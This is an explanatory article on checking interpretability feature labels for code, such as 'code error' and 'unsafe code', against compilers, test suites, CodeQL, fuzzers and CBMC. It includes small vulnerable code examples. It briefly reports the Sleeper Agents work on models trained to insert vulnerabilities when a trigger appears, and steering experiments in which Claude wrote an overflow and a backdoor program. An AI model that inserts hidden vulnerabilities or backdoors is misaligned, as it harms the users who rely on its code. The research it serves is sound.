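# Testing interpretability feature labels such as "code error" and "unsafe code" against static analyzers, fuzzers and other program oracles

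## What is a feature label, and how can a program tool check it?

A language model is a neural network that turns each piece of text it reads into long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. They have found internal signals that respond to recognisable things in the text, and they give the signals short names such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "code error" or "unsafe code". They call the signal a feature and the name its label. For most labels, the only check is the judgement of a person or another model, because no instrument measures, say, flattery in a paragraph. When a label names a defect in code, though, compilers, test suites, static analyzers and similar tools can often establish whether a program has that defect without looking at the model. A tool used this way is called a program oracle.

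### From activations to features

A model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector often of a few thousand numbers. The layers read from and write to one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Information moves only forward along the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the word "bar", whose activation cannot depend on whether the rest of the sentence is about closing hours or metal. The same limit applies to code, where whether a line is harmless often depends on the next line.

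Single numbers in the vector can respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models hold more concepts than the vector has entries, and so lay the concepts along overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to pull these directions apart. It rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary, in three steps:

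- Encoder: $v = xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}$ gives every unit $i$ in the dictionary a raw score $v_i$.
- Threshold: $z_i = v_i$ if $v_i \ge \theta_i$, and $z_i = 0$ otherwise, so that weak scores vanish.
- Decoder: $\hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$ rebuilds the activation from the surviving units. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one unit.

Training rewards a rebuilt $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and penalises the number or size of the non-zero units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three SAEs on activations from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million units and a threshold of zero. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

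At no point does anyone tell the SAE what to look for. Probes work the other way round: a researcher starts from a property and a set of examples with and without it. A linear probe learns a direction $w$ such that $\text{sigmoid}(h \cdot w)$, a number between 0 and 1, predicts whether the activation $h$ comes from an example with the property. A mean-difference direction needs no fitting at all:

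$$w = \text{mean}(h \text{ with the property}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ without it}).$$

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of direction from only 144 examples per concept, half of them positive. Researchers name such a direction before building it, but it may track something that just happens to occur alongside the property in those examples.

SAE features are labeled after they are learned. Someone collects the texts on which a feature is most active and writes down what they seem to have in common, though language models now do much of this work. The label is a guess about texts that nobody has looked at yet. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) call a feature description "a hypothesis about its behavior". They count selected activating examples alone as weak support,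 and correct predictions on unseen positive and negative cases as moderate support. Stronger support requires hard negatives, which are cases that look as if they have the property but don't.

### One faulty function and five oracles

Code supplies hard negatives cheaply, because a small edit can remove a defect and leave everything else in place. This C function is meant to return a copy of a string:

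```c
char *copy_string(const char *s) {
    char *d = malloc(strlen(s));
    strcpy(d, s);
    return d;
}
```

A C string ends with a zero byte. `strlen` doesn't count that byte but `strcpy` copies it, so the copy runs one byte past the end of the buffer `d`. The corrected version allocates the extra byte with `malloc(strlen(s) + 1)`.

Five kinds of oracle could examine the function:

- A compiler translates source code into machine code. Its type checker rejects operations on the wrong kind of data.
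- A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, counted a model's Python solution as correct if it passed all three tests for the problem.
- A static analyzer examines code without running it and reports suspected defects. CodeQL's *No space for zero terminator* documents a rule for exactly this mistake and files it under three entries of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of kinds of software weakness.
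- A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs in search of failures. LLVM's *libFuzzer* keeps track of which code each input reaches and mutates the inputs so as to reach more. It works best with a sanitizer, a set of checks compiled into the program; Clang's *AddressSanitizer* catches reads and writes outside a buffer at the moment they happen.
- A formal proof tool reasons about all inputs at once. CBMC turns a program into logical constraints and has a solver search for an input that violates a stated property.

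The expected results on the two versions differ from tool to tool.

| Oracle | Faulty version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and type checker | Compiles; the types are right. With optimisation and warnings on, GCC may warn of the extra byte | Compiles |
| Test suite | Usually passes: the copied text is right, and the stray byte often lands in padding that the allocator left | Passes |
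| Static analyzer (CodeQL) | Reports the allocation | No report |
| Fuzzer with sanitizer | Stops with an out-of-bounds error on the first non-empty string | No error on the inputs tried |
| Formal proof (CBMC) | Returns an input that causes the overflow, with the steps leading to it | Proves that no such input exists, under stated assumptions |

The assumptions in the last row matter even for a three-line function. According to Ubuntu Manpages' *cbmc*, the proof holds only up to a given number of loop iterations, which here limits the length of the string. Another assumption is whether `malloc` can return a null pointer, as it does when memory runs out. If the analysis allows for that, both versions have a further defect, because neither checks the pointer before copying. The corrected version fixes only the overflow, so a test of an "unsafe code" label needs to specify first which kind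 of unsafety the oracle checks for.

If the label refers to the overflow, the feature should be active somewhere in the faulty function and inactive throughout the corrected one. The two texts differ only by `+ 1`, so a feature that instead responds to `strcpy`, or to C string handling in general, will be active in both and fail the test.

A third version makes the test harder by replacing `strcpy` in the faulty function with `memcpy(d, s, strlen(s))`. The copy now writes exactly as many bytes as the buffer holds, so nothing overflows, although the result lacks its final zero byte and is not a proper C string. This version is identical to the faulty one up to the end of the `malloc` line, and so are the model's activations, because they depend only on the text so far. A feature that fires on `malloc(strlen(s))` therefore cannot be tracking the overflow itself at that point, and is at most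 detecting a warning sign of one.

An oracle can rely on the same warning sign as a feature, so the two can agree about a function and both be wrong. CodeQL's tutorial *Detecting a potential buffer overflow* builds a simple query that finds any `malloc` call whose size is a bare `strlen` call. The query doesn't report the corrected version, because the size there is an addition that contains a `strlen` call. It doesn't check the copying step, so it would also report the `memcpy` version. The GCC compiler had a similar fault. In *bogus "writing one too many bytes" warning for memcpy with strlen argument*, Martin Sebor, posting as msebor (2020), showed that GCC gave the same warning for a `strcpy` version, where it was right, and for a `memcpy` version, where it was wrong. GCC 11 fixed this.

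### Counting agreement

A feature gives one number per token, but an oracle usually gives one verdict per function or line, so researchers have to pool the token values to compare the two. Wu and colleagues take the highest value in the text. Jørgensen and Hansen take the share of tokens on which the feature is active and try cut-offs from 5% to 95%. The choice can change the result, because a feature that fires on only one token of a long function passes under the highest-value rule but fails under the share rule.

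Once every function has a yes or no from each side, four counts describe the agreement. Take 100 functions, of which 20 contain the overflow:

| | Overflow | No overflow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Feature silent | 8 | 76 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that are on faulty functions, here 12 of 16, or 75%. Recall, which some papers call sensitivity, is the share of faulty functions on which the feature fires, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The base rate is the share of all functions that have the defect, here 20%.

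Precision depends heavily on the base rate. The feature above fires on 60% of faulty functions and on 5% of sound ones (4 of 80). In a set of 100 faulty and 100 sound functions, it would fire on 60 faulty and 5 sound ones, for a precision of 92%. In a set of 1,000 functions of which only 20 are faulty, the same feature would fire on 12 faulty and 49 sound ones, and its precision would drop to 20%. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate.

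AUROC uses the feature's strength and needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty function scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. If two faulty functions score 9 and 4, and three sound ones score 6, 1 and 0, the faulty function scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average. Unlike precision, AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing test sets. For the same reason, a feature can have a respectable AUROC even when most of its alarms are false.

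In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 such measures by replacing the correct concept with one that was too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. AUROC failed, as did recall and precision when used alone. The measures that passed include F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.67 for the table above.

### Fires only, fires always, and does work

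The label "unsafe code" can mean three separate things: that the feature fires only on unsafe code, that it fires on all unsafe code, or, as the strongest claim, that the model uses the feature when it reads or writes such code.

Precision measures how far a feature fires only on what its label describes, and recall measures how far it fires on all of it. An oracle can supply the verdicts for both. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a unit is active on the three pictures of dogs and cats in a set of six animal pictures. The label "animal" has perfect precision but a recall of one half, while "dog" has perfect recall but a precision of two thirds. The label "pet" is perfect on both. Similarly, a feature that fires only on missing terminator bytes would have perfect precision as an "unsafe code" feature but very low recall, because most unsafe code is unsafe for other reasons. The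 low recall would be the fault of an overly broad label rather than of the feature.

Some papers swap the terms "precision" and "recall". Oikarinen and colleagues use the label to predict the feature, so their recall is precision as used above, and their precision is recall. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) follows the same convention. It tests "activates on" and "only activates on" with two separate sets of sentences, one built from the label and one from strings that activate the neuron.

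On ordinary text, it has been harder to test whether a feature fires on all text that matches its label than whether it fires only on such text. Templeton and colleagues scored how well activating passages matched a label, but had trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires on matching text, partly because they had no unbiased way to generate such text. For code, an oracle can sort existing programs into those with the defect and those without, so nobody has to write examples to fit the label.

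No amount of agreement with an oracle shows that the model uses the feature. A signal can track overflows perfectly and have no effect on the next token. Testing for use takes an intervention, and the common one is steering: changing the activation along the feature's direction while the model runs. To hold feature $f$, with decoder direction $w_f$, at a chosen strength $\alpha$, one replaces

$$x \;\rightarrow\; x + (\alpha - z_f)\,w_f$$

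and lets the remaining layers carry on from there. Everything else in $x$, including the part that the SAE failed to rebuild, stays as it was. When Templeton and colleagues held an "unsafe code" feature at five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote the very bug in the function above, a `strlen` allocation one byte too short for the `strcpy`, and also failed to free the memory. Without steering it did neither. An oracle can still help at this stage by examining the code that a steered model writes, but the evidence comes from the comparison between the steered and the unsteered model.

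Even a successful intervention may not show what the model ordinarily does. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a pathway that had been dormant. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use a feature, because deleting the feature may not change the output if a second pathway carries the same information.

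## What evidence do such labels usually rest on?

The labels "code error" and "unsafe code" come from Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues had found features for simple topics, such as bridges and brain science, and wanted to know whether other features showed a deeper understanding of a subject. They looked at code because it allows precise statements about what is correct. Most of their evidence came from small experiments that they designed and interpreted by hand.

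### The "code error" feature

"Scaling Monosemanticity" begins its discussion of code errors with a Python session in which the function `add(left, right)` returns the misspelt `left + rihgt`. Feature 1013764 of the smallest SAE fired almost continuously once the misspelt name appeared.

The next tests by Templeton and colleagues each ruled out another explanation. The feature also fired on the same typing error in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on "rihgt" in an English request for walking directions, so it was not responding to typing errors of every kind. To check whether it responded only to typing errors in code, they tried two pieces of correctly spelled Python, a division by zero and a function call to print a message −1 times. The feature fired on both.

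They then read texts from public datasets on which the feature was active. They found array overflows, writes to a null pointer, assertions that 1 equals 2, strings passed where a function expected a number, and programs that exit with a nonzero status code. They concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code. A footnote adds that they had "not established that it exhaustively represents all forms of errors in code", and that they suspected there were many features for different kinds of error.

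They didn't compare the feature with the verdicts of a tool, although for these texts the verdicts are easy to work out:

| Text | Feature | What a compiler or interpreter would report |
|---|---|---|
| `left + rihgt` in Python or Scheme | Fires | An error when the function runs, because the name is undefined |
| `left + rihgt` in C | Fires | An error at compilation |
| "turn rihgt" in English | Silent | Not applicable |
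| `1 / 0` in Python | Fires | An error |
| `repeat("hello", -1)` in Python | Fires | No error; the loop runs zero times |
| `exit 1` in a script | Fires | No error; the script ends and signals failure on purpose |

The last two rows may not fit the label. Printing a message −1 times makes little sense, but Python accepts the request and prints nothing. A test that used the interpreter as its oracle would count this as a false alarm, though a person considering what the caller wanted might count it as a hit.

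The texts that activate the feature most strongly also make it hard to tell whether it responds to errors or to talk of crashing. Nearly all the published examples look like code written to fail, often to show other people what happens, and several contain names that describe the failure in English. One defines a function named `thisFunctionCrashes`, which calls `undefinedVariable`. Another imports a module called `notAValidPythonModule`, and a C++ template calls `t.hahahaICrash()`. The faulty `copy_string` function contains no such hints and is closer to the bugs that programmers overlook.

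A useful further control would have been to misspell the parameter as `rihgt` too, so that it matches the variable and the function runs without any error. A feature for odd-looking variable names should still activate on that version, but a feature for errors should not. The study reports no such test.

The evidence so far concerns what makes the feature fire. To test whether Claude uses the feature, the researchers steered it. When they held it at three times its highest observed value, Claude responded to a correct `add(1, 2)` with an invented error message that Python cannot add two integers. When they held it at minus five times that value, Claude answered 3 for the misspelt function, as though the bug weren't there. When they added an extra input prompt at the end of the session, Claude retyped the function with the correct spelling, though they noted that this last result depended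 on the details of the prompt.

Steering shows that the feature has a strong effect, but not what it represents. The hand-made code examples were all terminal sessions, in which a faulty line is followed immediately by an error message. A feature that represented "an error message comes next" would fire on most of the same examples, and steering it would add and remove messages in the same way. The corrected spelling fits "code error" better, but it is the most fragile of the three results. Testing the feature on faulty code in an ordinary source file, where no output follows, would better distinguish the two readings.

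### "Unsafe code" and backdoors

Templeton and colleagues found the "unsafe code" feature, number 570621 of the same SAE, through a more systematic search than usual. They usually tried a few prompts and looked at which features fired, but in this one case they fitted a linear classifier to a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code, using the SAE's feature activations as input, to find features that distinguish the two. They adapted the dataset from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt contained a trigger.

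Such a search can produce a match by luck. Suppose that each of the SAE's 1,048,576 units fired at random on half of all programs. The chance that a given unit fires on all of ten vulnerable programs and on none of ten secure ones would be 1 in $2^{20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576. On average, one unit would separate the twenty programs perfectly without having anything to do with security. Real features fire much more rarely and are not independent of each other, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a feature that researchers choose from a million candidates needs a second test on programs they did not use to choose it.

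The other evidence for the label is the texts that activate the feature most and the steering experiment in which Claude wrote an overflow. The feature also fires on pictures of people bypassing security measures, although the SAE was trained only on text, so "circumventing security" might describe it better than "unsafe code". The choice of label affects measured precision, because a picture or a blog post about break-ins would be a false positive for "unsafe code" but a correct detection for "circumventing security", and a test set containing only functions would not reveal this.

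A third feature, from the largest SAE, fires on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, and on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. When the researchers used the feature to steer Claude, it wrote a program that opens a network port and sends the user's input there, with helpful comments and a variable named `socket_backdoor`. Someone planting a real backdoor is unlikely to label it so openly. The result links the feature to backdoors as people discuss them, but gives little reason to expect it to fire on disguised ones.

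Templeton and colleagues did not report precision or recall against a compiler, a static analyzer or any other independent tool for any of the three features. (Tahimic and Cheng later compared error features of another model with test suites.) The study did include a numerical check of the labels for four other features, which represented the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well about 1,000 activations of each feature matched its label, and strong activations matched much better than weak ones. The researchers also rated a random sample of features to compare them with neurons, but they did not score the code features separately.

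### How a language model scores a label

Nobody can devise experiments by hand for millions of features. In the usual automated procedure, a second language model, the judge, helps to test the label that the first one wrote. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, describe several forms of the test, and other researchers add a generation test:

- Simulation: the judge reads the label and a text, and predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.
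- Detection: the judge reads the label and a short text, and answers whether the feature activates anywhere in it.
- Highlight scoring: the judge sees a text with some tokens marked, and answers whether the feature activates on those tokens. The interpretability literature calls this "fuzzing", but it has nothing to do with program fuzzers.
- Generation: a model writes new texts that fit the label, and the researchers check whether the feature fires on them.

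Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge must produce a number for every token. Detection and highlight scoring need only a yes or no, and researchers usually report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating texts that the judge accepts and the share of other texts that it rejects. If the judge accepts 45 of 50 activating texts and rejects 40 of 50 others, the score is (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85.

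A code label's score depends heavily on the comparison texts, which are often random passages from a large collection. Most of those passages contain no code. If a feature fires only on faulty code but is labeled "computer code", the judge would accept all 50 activating texts. If only 5 of the 50 random texts contained code, it would reject the other 45, and the label would score 0.95 even though it omits the word "error". To test that word, the comparison texts would have to be correct programs.

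Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, point out this lopsidedness in general terms. Slightly broad labels do well in detection, because they cover every activating text, while slightly narrow ones do well in generation, because every text that the model writes falls inside the feature's range. Detection mainly tests how many of the texts on which the feature fires match the label, which corresponds to precision as defined earlier for the 100 functions. Generation tests on how many label-matching texts the feature fires, which corresponds to recall. (Boggust and colleagues swap the two words, as Oikarinen and colleagues do.)

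### Four measures at once

Because each test misses different problems, *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines several. It gives each feature-label pair four scores, usually with GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, as the judge.

Clarity is a generation test. The judge writes texts from the label, and the score shows how well the feature's activations separate them from random texts:

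$$G = |\,2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1\,|$$

This is AUROC on a new scale, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts sampled from the feature's highest activations and from lower ones. The judge rates each text 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. The score excludes texts rated 1 and measures how well the feature's activation separates those rated 2 from those rated 0.

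Purity takes the same rated texts and asks whether other things also cause strong activations. It is the average precision,

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j,$$

where $p_j$ and $r_j$ are precision and recall when the cut-off for "fires" sits at the $j$-th highest activation.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers steer the model by multiplying the feature's activation by various factors, and the judge rates the texts that the model then writes. $R_0$ is the share of texts with the concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share that any factor produces. The score is $(R_{\max} - R_0)/(1 - R_0)$, or zero if steering never raises the share. For example, a rise from 10% to 40% gives a score of 0.33.

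The five functions from the earlier AUROC example show how responsiveness and purity differ. The faulty functions had activations of 9 and 4, and the sound ones 6, 1 and 0. AUROC was 0.83, so responsiveness is 0.67. Purity is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 0.83, because precision is 1 at the first faulty function and ⅔ at the second. If each sound function occurred ten times, responsiveness would stay the same, but purity would fall to 0.58 because only two of the twelve functions with activations of 4 or more would be faulty. Purity therefore depends on the base rate, as precision does, and in FADE the base rate depends partly on how the researchers sample the texts.

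Puri and colleagues used the four scores to examine labels that other groups had published. For a sample of neuron labels from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the 10% that had the best simulation scores to the rest. The top 10% were only marginally better in clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse in purity. A neuron whose label has a good simulation score can therefore also fire strongly on unrelated inputs.

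They found lower scores in larger dictionaries too. They used SAEs for Google's model Gemma 2 2B and the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects features and their descriptions. Average clarity fell from 0.43 in an SAE with about 16,000 units to 0.29 in one with about 65,000, and purity fell from 0.60 to 0.56. They attribute this to larger dictionaries dividing concepts more finely, which makes it harder for the labelling model to describe the exact concept. If so, a feature for one particular kind of bug may well get a vague label such as "programming errors".

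Faithfulness was low, at 0.17 for the smaller SAE and 0.13 for the larger. Steering with a typical feature therefore seldom made the model write about what the feature's label describes, and the striking demonstrations with Claude may not be representative.

### Well-scored features that miss cases

Even when the texts that activate a feature clearly have something in common, the feature may not activate on other texts of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using a label. For each feature, they collected 15 activating texts and trimmed each to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. They then used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

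They applied the test to an SAE with about a million units, again for Gemma 2 2B. Of the features they tested, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, which is very good by the usual standard. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (1.7%) on a fifth or fewer. So a high score didn't guarantee that a particular feature would do well, though most did.

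Human ratings suggest that when texts written by GPT-4.1-mini failed to activate a feature, the problem was mostly with the feature rather than the text. Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 of these texts with texts that did activate the feature, without telling them which kind they were rating. The raters found 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's activating texts, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts.

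Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 units to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one.

These averages may be too favourable for features about bugs. A feature entered the test only if it fired on at least 15 texts in a sample of two million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of those texts after they were cut to about twenty tokens. In the million-unit SAEs, 79% of features failed these conditions. A feature for a rare vulnerability would probably fail them too, as would one that depends on a declaration thirty lines earlier.

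High sensitivity is also weak evidence for a broad label. The feature for missing terminator bytes has very low recall as an "unsafe code" feature, but it could still have a perfect sensitivity score of 1.0, because a model that imitates its activating texts will only write more code with missing terminator bytes. Measuring recall for "unsafe code" requires examples drawn from a definition of unsafe code rather than from the feature's activating texts.

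### A web development label that meant Dart

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a programming label that was too broad. On Neuronpedia, a feature of Gemma 2 9B was described as coding syntax and elements of web development or programming instructions. A model used this description to write a sentence about putting a button into an HTML template, and the feature's activation was 0. He and colleagues had trained their own labelling model, which learns from the activations that its labels produce. It described the feature as references to Google's programming language Dart and its core library. A sentence written from that label produced an activation of 135.54, compared with the feature's highest value recorded on Neuronpedia, 80.59.

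Another feature of the same model went through three labels during training. Texts written from the label "HTML tags and their attributes" never activated it, and neither did texts written from a label describing the opening tag for a table footnote. The final label named the tags for superscript text, and every text written from it activated the feature.

Both original labels were plausible, since Dart is a language for building apps and web pages, and a superscript tag is an HTML tag. Someone who read only the activating texts would have had little reason to doubt the labels. Only new text exposed the mistakes, and the same could happen with "code error" if the feature responds to, for example, undefined names in terminal sessions.

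The correction is also biased, because He et al. reward a label for the strongest activation among the texts written from it. A label can therefore score well by naming one reliable trigger, with no penalty for omitting others, so the Dart label may be correct but incomplete. Most labels also remained unreliable. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, generation accuracy rose from 21% with Neuronpedia's default labels to 46% with the new ones. Labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, reached 40%.

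### What a judge can miss in code

Apart from the activations themselves, every score so far rests on a language model's judgment of whether a text fits a label. This is a small risk for "Golden Gate Bridge", because the bridge is either in the text or not. The risk is greater for code defects, which may not be apparent from the text. For example, if an excerpt of `copy_string` ended at the `malloc` line, no judge could tell the `strcpy` version from the `memcpy` version.

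Judges in this work normally see short excerpts. Paulo and Belrose show theirs 32 tokens at a time, which is a few lines of code. But a feature can depend on everything earlier in the text. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude that fires on the name `bar` when `bar` is a function that adds two numbers, but not when it multiplies them. The feature fires even when `bar` only calls another function that does the adding. A judge who sees the line `tmp = bar(1, 2)` without the definitions cannot check the label "addition" and may well mark a correct firing as a mistake.

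A longer excerpt would remove that obstacle, but the judge would still have to recognise the defect. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as unreliable at detecting vulnerabilities, yet finds that their internal activations distinguish vulnerable from secure code precisely. If a model's activations are better than its answers, a judge of similar ability will sometimes reject a correct feature. That description applies to the models of mid-2025, and a stronger judge would make fewer such errors. But scoring thousands of features takes many calls, so researchers choose cheap judges. When Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o, the two agreed on 93% of the texts in which GPT-4o found no trace of the concept, 79% of those in which it found a clear trace and 45% of those in between. These figures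 measure only the agreement between two models, neither of which had run any code.

Mistakes that the judge shares with the model under study are harder to notice than its other mistakes. Both have learned from much the same public code, in which `strcpy` often appears next to warnings about overflows. If the feature fires on `strcpy` and the judge also treats `strcpy` as a sign of danger, their outputs will match on safe and unsafe uses alike, and the label "buffer overflow" will get a high score. CodeQL's simple `malloc` query had the same weakness, but anyone can read its rule.

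Agreement with people doesn't solve the problem either. Paulo and Belrose asked people and models to find the odd one out among five excerpts, four of which activate the same feature. Across 56 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with that of the human raters. This is good evidence that a model can stand in for a human reader, but a person who looks at a few lines of C for several seconds also judges by how the code looks.

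Structured labels remove some of the vagueness. Boggust and colleagues replace free description with a small formal language. A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches all forms of a word, and a field matches anything in a category, such as colours. Modifiers can sequence these elements, offer alternatives, make an element optional or restrict it to a context such as politics. In tests on GPT-2 and Gemma 2, the structured labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two common methods.

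For code, the main advantage is that a label made only of symbols can be checked without a judge. If a feature responds to `strlen` inside `malloc`, its label can be `[:symbol malloc(strlen(:]`, and a plain text search will find every match. This label also shows that the feature responds to a pattern of characters, whereas "buffer overflow" would suggest that it responds to the defect. But the language has no element for how a program behaves. It can express that a later line copies more bytes than the buffer holds only through a field or context called "buffer overflow", and a judge still has to decide which programs belong in it. Boggust and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, which had also written the labels, to make that decision.

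## What can each program oracle establish, and how often is it wrong?

Compilers, test suites, static analyzers, fuzzers and proof tools replace a judge's opinion about code with verdicts that anyone can reproduce. Those verdicts can still be wrong, and each tool checks for something narrower than "code error" or "unsafe code". A researcher comparing a feature with one of these tools needs to know what they can conclude when the tool reports a problem and when it doesn't.

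### "Error" needs a specification

The Python function `def f(a, b): return a - b` is correct if it is meant to subtract the tax from a gross price, and wrong if it is meant to add the tax to a net price. The code alone does not show which was intended. To call a program wrong, we have to compare what it does with a specification, a statement of what it should do.

Each oracle's specification comes from a different source. A compiler applies the definition of the programming language. A sanitizer relies on C's ban on access outside a buffer, which applies whatever the program is for. A test suite contains the results its author expected, and a security rule reflects its author's view of which data an attacker can control.

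The specification determines, for instance, whether Claude's "code error" feature fired correctly on the call that prints a message −1 times. It's best to choose the specification before looking at the activations, because afterward you can find one that fits almost any firing.

### Why no analyzer can be right about every program

Even with a clear specification, a perfect tool is impossible. Rice's theorem (1953) applies to properties of a program's behavior rather than its text. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

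A perfect overflow detector cannot exist. For any program P that cannot overflow, we could write a new program that runs P and then calls the faulty `copy_string`. The new program would overflow exactly when P finishes, so a perfect detector would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs.

The designer of an analyzer therefore has to accept some kind of failure. The tool can give false alarms by reporting every defect it cannot rule out, miss defects by reporting only those it can prove, or give no answer for some programs. Many practical analyzers both miss defects and give false alarms, because their designers also want them to finish quickly.

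The theorem doesn't imply any particular failure rate, and a tool may well be right about every program in a particular test set. The theorem also doesn't apply to two kinds of question. A tool can decide exactly whether a program's text obeys fixed rules of grammar, which compilers rely on. It can also, at least in principle, settle questions about a limited number of steps and inputs by covering every case, which bounded proofs rely on.

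### Compilers and type checkers

A compiler or interpreter groups the characters of a program into words and symbols, then fits these into a tree according to the language's grammar. If no tree fits, the program has a syntax error. A type checker then gives each expression a type, such as "whole number" or "string", and looks for operations that the language forbids on those types. Both checks are exact, apart from rare bugs in the tools.

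But they only show that a program breaks the language's rules, not that it would fail. Java rejects `int n = true ? 1 : "one";` even though the program would always choose the number. Conversely, Python's compiler accepts the function that returns `left + rihgt`, because Python looks up names only when the line runs. A program that compiles can still give wrong results, and the faulty `copy_string` compiles too.

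In practice, most wrong labels from a compiler come from problems outside the code itself, such as a missing library or an incomplete file, which also stop compilation. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) had ten language models write C and C++ programs, and some files failed to compile because of unsupported libraries or the wrong platform rather than faulty syntax. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) automatically installed publicly available libraries for programs that three other models had written. CodeQL could then analyze all of the Python programs and 99% of the C programs, but only 87% of the Java programs, probably because Java is stricter about compilation. Labeling every failed build "syntax error" would mislabel some code with valid syntax, so the label needs to take the error message into account.

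### Test suites

A failed test identifies a specific input on which the program violates its specification. The failure is a false alarm if the expected output is wrong, or if the task allows several correct answers and the test accepts only one.

A pass shows much less than a failure. The function `def leap(y): return y % 4 == 0` gives the right answer for 2020, 2023 and 2024, but wrongly classifies 1900 as a leap year. If a bug affects 1% of inputs and a suite has three randomly chosen tests, as many as Tahimic and Cheng used per problem, the chance that all three miss it is 0.99³, or 97%. Test authors usually do better than random choice because they deliberately pick awkward cases, but a "correct" label still only means that the code gave the right answers on the tested inputs.

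Tests work well for checking the label "wrong result" but are poor at finding security flaws, because a vulnerable program usually does its normal job correctly. They also give one result for the whole program, so if a feature fires on line 12 of a failing program, they don't show whether the mistake is on line 12.

### How a static analyzer follows data

CodeQL converts a program into a database of facts, such as which expression is an argument of which call and which value can reach which variable. A query then searches the database for a pattern. Many security queries trace data from where an attacker can supply it to where it can do harm.

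Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, give an example that Google's Gemini wrote for a web server. Slightly shortened, it reads:

```python
def img():
    name = request.args.get('name')
    filepath = f"images/{name}"
    return send_file(filepath)
```

A query for this kind of flaw has four parts:

- Source: `request.args.get('name')`, because any visitor to the site can choose this value.
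- Steps: the value passes into `name`, and from there into the longer string `filepath`.
- Sink: `send_file(filepath)`, which sends the named file to the visitor.
- Barrier: an operation that makes the value harmless. This function has none. (CodeQL users also call a barrier a "sanitizer", but it is unrelated to the run-time checks of that name.)

The query reports each path that leads from a source to a sink without passing a barrier. Here the vulnerability is real, because a visitor who requests `../../etc/passwd` receives a system file from outside the image folder. IBM's watsonx generated a version that calls `send_from_directory('images', name)`, which serves only files inside that folder, and CodeQL did not report it.

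An alarm shows that such a path exists in CodeQL's model of the program. The alarm is false if the program can never take that path, or if a custom check that the query doesn't recognise already makes the path safe. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) attributes false alarms to rules that describe risky patterns too broadly, and missed flaws to their dependence on particular paths, values or run-time behaviour. It therefore treats CodeQL's results as a proxy for security, not proof.

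Code may be unsafe even when the query reports nothing, because the query may lack the relevant source, step or sink. Suppose the example began `def img(name):` and nothing showed that `name` comes from a visitor. The query would normally find no source and report nothing, although the function is just as dangerous when a web server calls it. This matters for interpretability work, which often uses short functions cut out of their programs.

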